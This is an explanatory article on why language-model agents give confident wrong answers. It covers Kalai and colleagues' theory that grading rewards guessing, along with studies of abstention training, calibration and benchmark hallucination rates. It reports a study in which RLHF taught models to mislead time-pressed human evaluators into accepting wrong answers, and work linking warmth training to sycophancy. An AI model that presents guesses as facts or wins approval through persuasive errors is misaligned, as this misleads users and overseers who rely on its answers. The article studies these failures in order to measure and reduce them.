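# Confident wrong answers from language-model agents, and why they look like correct ones without sources

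## What a confident wrong answer is, and what "indistinguishable" means

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do newer systems that search the web, run code and write up what they find. Much of what these systems write is true, but some is false. A confident wrong answer is a false statement that a system makes without any sign of doubt to distinguish it from its true ones. It appears in ordinary, well-written prose, and readers often cannot tell from the prose alone that it is wrong.

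In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three widely used chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai is the paper's first author, so the right answer was known. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). The actual title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai completed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. None of the three models searched the web, and none of the quoted answers expresses any doubt.

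Each invented title is plausible for a thesis in the field. Someone who knew where Kalai studied could have rejected the answers that named Harvard and MIT, but ChatGPT's answer names the right university and is off by one year. A reader who saw all three answers would know that at least two were wrong, since a dissertation has one title, but most readers see only one answer.

Researchers usually call confident wrong answers hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use the word in its common sense, to mean a plausible falsehood. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter definition, which counts a wrong answer only if the model does not explicitly express uncertainty. They note that current models write fluently by default, so "plausible" describes nearly all their output and is too broad to be a useful distinction. Of the papers they reviewed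 from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Definitions also vary across benchmarks, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. "Confident" here describes only an answer's wording, not any inner state. Instead of answering confidently, a model can hedge, or abstain by declining to answer or writing "I don't know".

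### How the text comes about

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, notes that this text provides only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and answer helpfully.

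To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. No step looks up a fact. If a thesis title occurs often in the training text, the likeliest continuation will probably be the real title. If it occurs once or never, the likeliest continuation will still have the form of a thesis title. The model could instead say it doesn't know, but common methods of training and grading reward guessing. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) write in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated text with equal fluency. The training data also contain little or nothing about events after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, though the model may still answer questions about them.

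Many systems no longer rely on training alone. They also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents while the model is answering and adds them to the model's input, so that its predictions depend on those documents too. A reader can compare an answer from a document with the document itself, whereas an answer from training usually can't be traced to a single page, because it rests on numerical settings that the model acquired from a vast number of sentences.

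Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions. HalluHard treats references to nonexistent sources and claims that a real source does not support as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so the halving is of more lasting interest than either percentage.

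An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or code, and then reports a result. For example, the model writes a search query, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there, usually without a person approving each step. A deep research system is an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. The model writes that report by predicting one token at a time, as it does with any other text, and the reader often sees only the report.

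### The reader's odds

To say that right and wrong answers are indistinguishable is to make a claim about evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives it an exact form. The odds of an answer's being right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Reading the answer changes them as follows:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(features of the text | right) / P(features of the text | wrong)

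P(features of the text | right) is the probability that a right answer would have the text's features, such as fluency, detail and an assured tone. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often those features occur with right answers as with wrong ones. If it equals 1, the reader learns nothing from the features about whether the answer is right.

Suppose a system gets 76 of every 100 answers right, and that three quarters of its right answers and three quarters of its wrong ones are fluent, detailed and assured. A reader who picks out the answers with these qualities will have 57 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 76% of them will be right, the same share as in the full 100. If the qualities were nine times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the odds that an answer with them was right would be 28.5 to 1 instead of about 3.2 to 1, and the reader could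 be 97% sure of it.

Real likelihood ratios are seldom exactly 1. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in full and once with a key detail missing. They counted how often the answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so an answer without a hedge has a likelihood ratio of 88.9 to 75.3, or about 1.18. For the reader who began at 76%, the absence of a hedge raises the probability that the answer is right to about 79%, while a hedge lowers it to about 59%. A hedge is therefore the more useful signal, but about 18 of the 24 wrong answers in every 100 would not contain one. The 76% is only illustrative. The models in the study did worse, getting 39.1% of their attempted answers wrong even when the question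 was complete.

The features in the formula have to be taken together, because polish, detail and an assured tone tend to occur in the same answers. A reader who counts each as a separate point in an answer's favour will count the same weak evidence several times.

The formula also distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which people often conflate when they talk about "knowing how sure to be". Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A system that printed "76% sure" under every answer in the example would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its reader would know how many answers to distrust but not which ones.

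Before reading an answer, though, a reader can estimate how likely it is to be correct from the kind of question and the system's record, which are a better guide than the answer's wording. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models got 28.9% of complete, general-knowledge questions wrong, against 67.2% of specialist questions with missing detail. A reader who knows this should start by assuming about a 71% chance that an answer to the first kind of question is correct, and about a 33% chance for the second.

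### What can be settled from the text

A likelihood ratio near 1 applies to a reader who looks only at surface features. For some claims, the answer contains what the reader needs to check it. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. One DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The word has one D, which anyone who can read the question can count. Readers can also check arithmetic themselves and run code on an input whose correct output is known, and a competent reader can follow a proof line by line.

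A self-checking claim can pass its check and still be wrong. Sharpton and colleagues warn that code can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing. Sums can mislead in the same way. In a 2026 study presented in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them reliably. But when asked on 4 August how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, the fact-checkers worked out that this was the total of 14,526 arrivals reported up to 1 August, minus 2,316 in July. The subtraction is correct, so a reader who redid it would have found nothing wrong. But the answer covered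 one day too many, because the total included 1 August.

A reader can test other claims against what they already know, or against the rest of the text. A report that gives two dates for the same event has made at least one mistake, and a reader can see that without looking anything up. A specialist may notice that they have never heard of a supposedly important paper in their own field, which Sharpton and colleagues treat as a strong sign of fabrication. How many mistakes these tests catch depends on what the reader knows. A pharmacist may easily spot an error that a patient would not notice.

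Source-dependent claims, such as dates, quotations, dosages and the names of court cases, are different because a reader can check them only against something outside the text. For any person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the right one doesn't differ from the others in spelling, grammar or tone. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A suspicious reader might take 1 January for a placeholder, but nothing about 15 June suggests that it is wrong.

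Asking several times exposed that error because the model gave different dates and a person has only one birthday, but the second and third answers are evidence from outside the first. Asking again does not always lead to the truth. Kim and colleagues distinguish errors that some rewording of the question corrects from errors that no rewording they tried corrects. In the second case, the model may give a new wrong answer each time or repeat the same one. Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, as Sharpton and colleagues note, although disagreement does show which claims to check.

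A reader of a source-dependent claim needs a source trail, meaning links from the claim to the document it rests on, and from there to that document's date and current status. Citation support is narrower and means only that the cited document says what the claim says. A claim with citation support can still be false. The document may be years out of date, or the journal may have retracted (formally withdrawn) the paper, normally in a separate notice that a reader of the original may never see.

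Some wrong answers cannot be told apart from correct ones by reading alone, while others could be but are not, and the two problems need different remedies. No amount of attention to the wording would have revealed that Kalai's thesis titles were invented, but a library catalogue would have. A reader could have caught the miscounted Ds by counting. Readers do miss detectable errors. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people assess chatbot answers in three rounds and found that as the tasks became denser, the assessors relied more on surface cues and passed answers that were well formed and wrong. More careful reading would help with errors like these, but an invented case name has to be looked up.

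### Why fewer errors do not remove the problem

Models have become more accurate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a 4.2% rate for Google's model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis. By the test's own measure, this was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss also reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000. The number of cases can rise even as models become more accurate, because more lawyers may be using the tools and the tracker may be finding more of the cases. We can't tell from the count alone whether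 anyone is checking less.

However, readers will probably check less as accuracy rises. Suppose accuracy in the earlier example rises from 76% to 98%, with fluency and tone still equally common in right and wrong answers. A reader should be 98% confident in an answer both before and after reading it, and still cannot tell which two answers in a hundred are false. Checking also finds errors less often. If each check takes ten minutes, a reader of the older system finds an error for about every 40 minutes of work, while a reader of the newer one works for more than eight hours per error, mostly confirming that correct answers are correct.

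Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will stop checking AI output altogether once the tools are right often enough. People who keep checking may also do it less well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes are costly, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so verifying highly accurate output can cost more than verifying poor output. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI they supervise becomes more accurate.

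## Why language models answer when they do not know

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict the next token. The later stages are called post-training. Kalai and colleagues, who collected the invented dissertation titles, argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training removes many of these errors but leaves others, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment on four commercial models.

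### Writing valid text and recognising it

The argument about pretraining compares writing a text that contains no errors with judging whether a finished text is valid, a task Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. They prove that if a model's probabilities poorly distinguish valid texts from invalid ones, the model must make errors when it writes. This link is useful because statisticians already understand a good deal about why classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, make mistakes.

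Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into V, the valid ones, and E, the ones that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. The model trains on a sample from a source that produces only valid texts. In the Is-It-Valid test, half the items come from that source and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. A text counts as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise as an error. For any such source and any model:

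err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes contains an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the model and the source in the total probability of the texts that the model would produce with a probability above 1/|E|.

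The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an erroneous text, the model writes that text with probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If it rejects valid texts, the model assigns each of them at most 1/|E|, and at most |V|/|E| in total. But the model's total probability for texts below the threshold must match the source's to within δ. So if the model gives the rejected valid texts less probability than the source does, the difference must go, to within δ, to erroneous texts below the threshold.

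Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. Pretraining reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling that total up or down would reduce the loss, so training should already have corrected it. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the confidence that a chatbot expresses in words.

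### Birthdays and other one-off facts

Suppose a model's training data never included someone's birthday, and the model has learned only that the answer is a date. It assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73% to two decimal places.

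A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, because Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid. Counting it raises |V| to 2. The model also gives all its probability to a reply that the source never produces, since the source always states the date. That makes δ equal to 1, and the bound falls below zero. So the theorem allows a model to make no errors, as long as its probabilities don't match the text it learned from.

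Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a model will lack. A fact that appears only once in the training text would be new to a model trained on everything except that example. The share of examples whose fact appears only once therefore estimates how often the next question will be about a fact missing from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

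The 20% is a rounded version of a more exact result. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of one-off facts and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the 20% becomes about 18%, but with only one million it becomes about 8%, so the rule of thumb suits very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down almost to sr, which means that the floor is not much too low.

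Consistent with this result, models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because many documents repeat those facts, while an ordinary person's date of birth may appear only in one obituary. Kalai and colleagues say that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data.

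The theorem explains invented references less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat the titles of books and articles, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how models represent information, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way. The model receives DEEPSEEK as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

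### What the theorem assumes

The proof treats every text as either valid or an error, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The birthday result also assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the answer follows no pattern, and that it can be written in only one way. Finally, it assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training text.

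These errors are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what they cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The plain-language companion to their paper explains that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A search engine helps a model with facts that someone has published, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when the search finds nothing.

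### How grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Guessing therefore never scores less than abstaining, and it scores more on average whenever q is above zero, even if q is only 1 in 365. The same holds for a model that can search the web.

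Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini ranks first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower original score did not mean that it had learned less. Guessing also raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. It answered about 62 more of every 100 questions but got only about six more right, which means that most of its abstentions had been justified.

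Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't change much while these benchmarks dominate, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and model versions. Their account is plausible because making a model more cautious would lower its headline score, but the paper does not measure how much of models' guessing comes from this pressure.

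### Stating the penalty

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question itself. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold t, above which an answer is worth giving. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points.

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a probability q of being right then has an expected score of

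q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

which is above zero only when q is above 0.75. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Setting t to zero brings back ordinary grading, t = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and t = 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

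Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers. The new element is telling the model the penalty as part of the question. When the penalty is hidden, its size can determine whether a model that guesses freely scores higher than one that rarely guesses. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

To test whether this would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The software kept the first answer if they agreed and recorded an abstention if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected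 it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The safeguard also helped with no penalty, but in that case the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers because the instructions ruled out abstaining.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model that has learned to follow a threshold in an exam may still have to work out the stakes when someone asks about a drug dose.

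### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the same kind of scoring into training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and an abstention earned r points, where the researchers varied r. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 65% when r = 0.3.

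With that reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were right, up from 67.5%, but the training removed almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

Granite-3.3-2B, a weaker model, abstained on every question at the same reward. It had answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training, so answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 points per question, while always abstaining would have earned 0.3. Always abstaining was therefore its best policy unless training could separate the answers that were likely to be right from the rest. On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training, it never abstained, and 34% of its answers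 were wrong.

Jha and colleagues got around this by first training Granite on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After further training with a reward of −0.5, wrong answers on the mathematics problems fell from about 50% to 26%, and correct answers fell from about 50% to 35%. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so small differences between methods mean little. Rewarding abstention can reduce errors, but the right reward depends on the model and the task.

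### Training on human approval

Post-training also uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and training steers the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters can only reward what seems right to them, so when they miss an error, training rewards the qualities that made the wrong answer convincing.

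Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks, although the researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model. The models are now old and the evaluators had little time, so the experiment shows that approval training can have this effect but not how large the effect is in current systems.

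Language models now do much of the rating, and they can create a similar pressure to answer. WildBench, the only benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' review that gave any credit for abstaining, uses models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a useful-looking answer with false statements. Kalai and colleagues add that automated graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

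### A commit-or-abstain circuit

Incentives explain why training favours answers, but not what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, each. The researchers mixed answerable questions with three kinds that the models should decline: questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions that required several documents, one of which they had removed.

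A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes each token's information separately. These components add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. Nguyen and colleagues defined the commit-abstain margin as the highest score of any token that would begin an ordinary answer minus the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The margin can be computed before the model writes anything. In 97.6% of cases, the model answered when the margin was positive and abstained when it was negative.

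The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

To find the components responsible, the researchers fitted each one with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. Most gates followed the pressure. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promoted answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open promoted abstention. The two groups together made up a median of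 5.2% of each model.

Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse the earlier components' effect. When the researchers multiplied the output of the answer-promoting components by ten, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. When they multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

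However, switching off the answer-promoting components made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changing the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, besides promoting answers, these components help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity to decide when to abstain. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did. It also cut the share of answerable questions that went unanswered from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the gain did not come from abstaining more freely. For questions of this kind, models contain usable information that their answers do not reflect. The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday for someone whose date of birth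 is on record.

### Guesses or hallucinations

"Hallucination" may be a misleading word if models produce false statements because training rewards guessing. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin. Most students will guess on a multiple-choice question but wouldn't invent a whole essay with sources, because the tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't hold a model back, and training has rewarded even its unlikely guesses when they turned out right. Alexander objects to "hallucination" because it suggests a bizarre, inhuman failure, when people guess too. He also cites research in which features associated with deception were active while a model was making something up, and takes this as evidence that the model registers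 that it is guessing.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that "confabulation" was a better term, since in psychology it means producing false memories or explanations without intending to deceive. One reader pointed to brain-imaging studies in which true and false memories produced different activity even though people endorsed both. On this view, an internal difference between true and invented answers doesn't show that a person or a model is aware of it. The circuit study found only signals related to whether a question was answerable, and such signals can affect a model's output without amounting to knowledge that the output is a guess.

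Another objection, which is correct, was that pretraining does penalise wrong guesses, since the loss rises when the model has given the actual next token a low probability. In pretraining, a model does best by spreading its probability over the plausible dates. The software then has to pick one, and the reader sees a single date with no sign that others were plausible. The comparison with an exam fits the later stages better, where benchmarks score a wrong answer and an abstention the same. Many of these errors are therefore well described as guesses, provided the word implies nothing about awareness.

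### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company launched in October 2026, measures both knowledge and the tendency to guess. It has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as a test without tools, so models cannot search the web. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is

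wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It therefore leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often the model answered the rest incorrectly.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference means it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, which leaves 10% for partial answers and abstentions. It gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, and about one in four of its definite answers (22 out of 90) was false.

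Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 59%. The table gives the rounded results for both models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | False share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

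Fable 5.1 would give a user about nine more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does and how easily the user can catch it.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 46. Its accuracy can therefore be no higher than about 48%, and it leaves at least half of the questions without a full answer. The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The 11% for Carbon is well above the 4.2% that Voss reported for the same model, which may be because the question sets or settings differed.

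The scores for Fable 5.1 are labeled "Default Fallback", which means that another model may have supplied some of the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an older Claude model took over on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its main set of tests on the earlier Claude Fable 5. The share for Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience may be different.

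Guessing has become less common among the leading models. When Artificial Analysis introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was only slightly above zero. The best score is now 54, even though the company has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer.

Artificial Analysis has also put part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal into practice. In its main index of model quality, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for another 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra guess raises the combined score from these two measures only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. The index also gives 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions on which only right answers count, so a wrong guess there still does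 not lower the score.

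## What tone and stated confidence reveal about accuracy

A reader without sources could still tell right answers from wrong ones if the system gave some sign of which were which. Researchers have looked for signs in an answer's wording, the percentage confidence a model states on request, the agreement among repeated answers, and the numbers the model computes as it writes. Each is somewhat informative for some models and tasks, but the more informative signs are harder for a user to see.

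### Scoring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and for each bin find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

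The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

In the invented example below, three systems answer the same ten questions. All three get the same six right and the other four wrong, but they state different levels of confidence.

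| Answers | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (right) | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 and 6 (right) | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 (wrong) | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 8 to 10 (wrong) | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

System A has perfect calibration but no discrimination, like the earlier system that printed "76% sure" under every answer. System A's constant 60% comes from an example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026).

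System B is also perfectly calibrated, because four of its five 80% answers and two of its five 40% answers are right. There are 24 ways to pair one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

System C looks badly overconfident, but a reader who knew how it scored right and wrong answers could find every error by rejecting anything below 90%. Changing its 95% scores to 100% and its 85% scores to 0% would also fix its calibration. No relabelling can separate System A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four real models, which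 a statistical correction cut to 0.03 or less. Their AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, and a correction that keeps the answers in the same order cannot raise it.

How high an AUROC needs to be depends on its use. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 39 of every 75. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and it would withhold less than 5% of them only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

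### Wording and tone

Anyone can read an answer's tone, but it is a weak signal of accuracy. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, scoring answers only by whether they contain a hedge gives an AUROC of about 0.57. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares several signals across five models and finds that, on every dataset tested, the confidence expressed in an answer's wording separates right from wrong answers less well than the model's token probabilities. Variation in meaning among repeated answers also separates them better than wording does.

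Developers can also change a model's tone for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which may still affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same intended content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original.

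The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

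Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm models' extra errors probably came from the warmth. All but the smallest of the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not lost ability in general.

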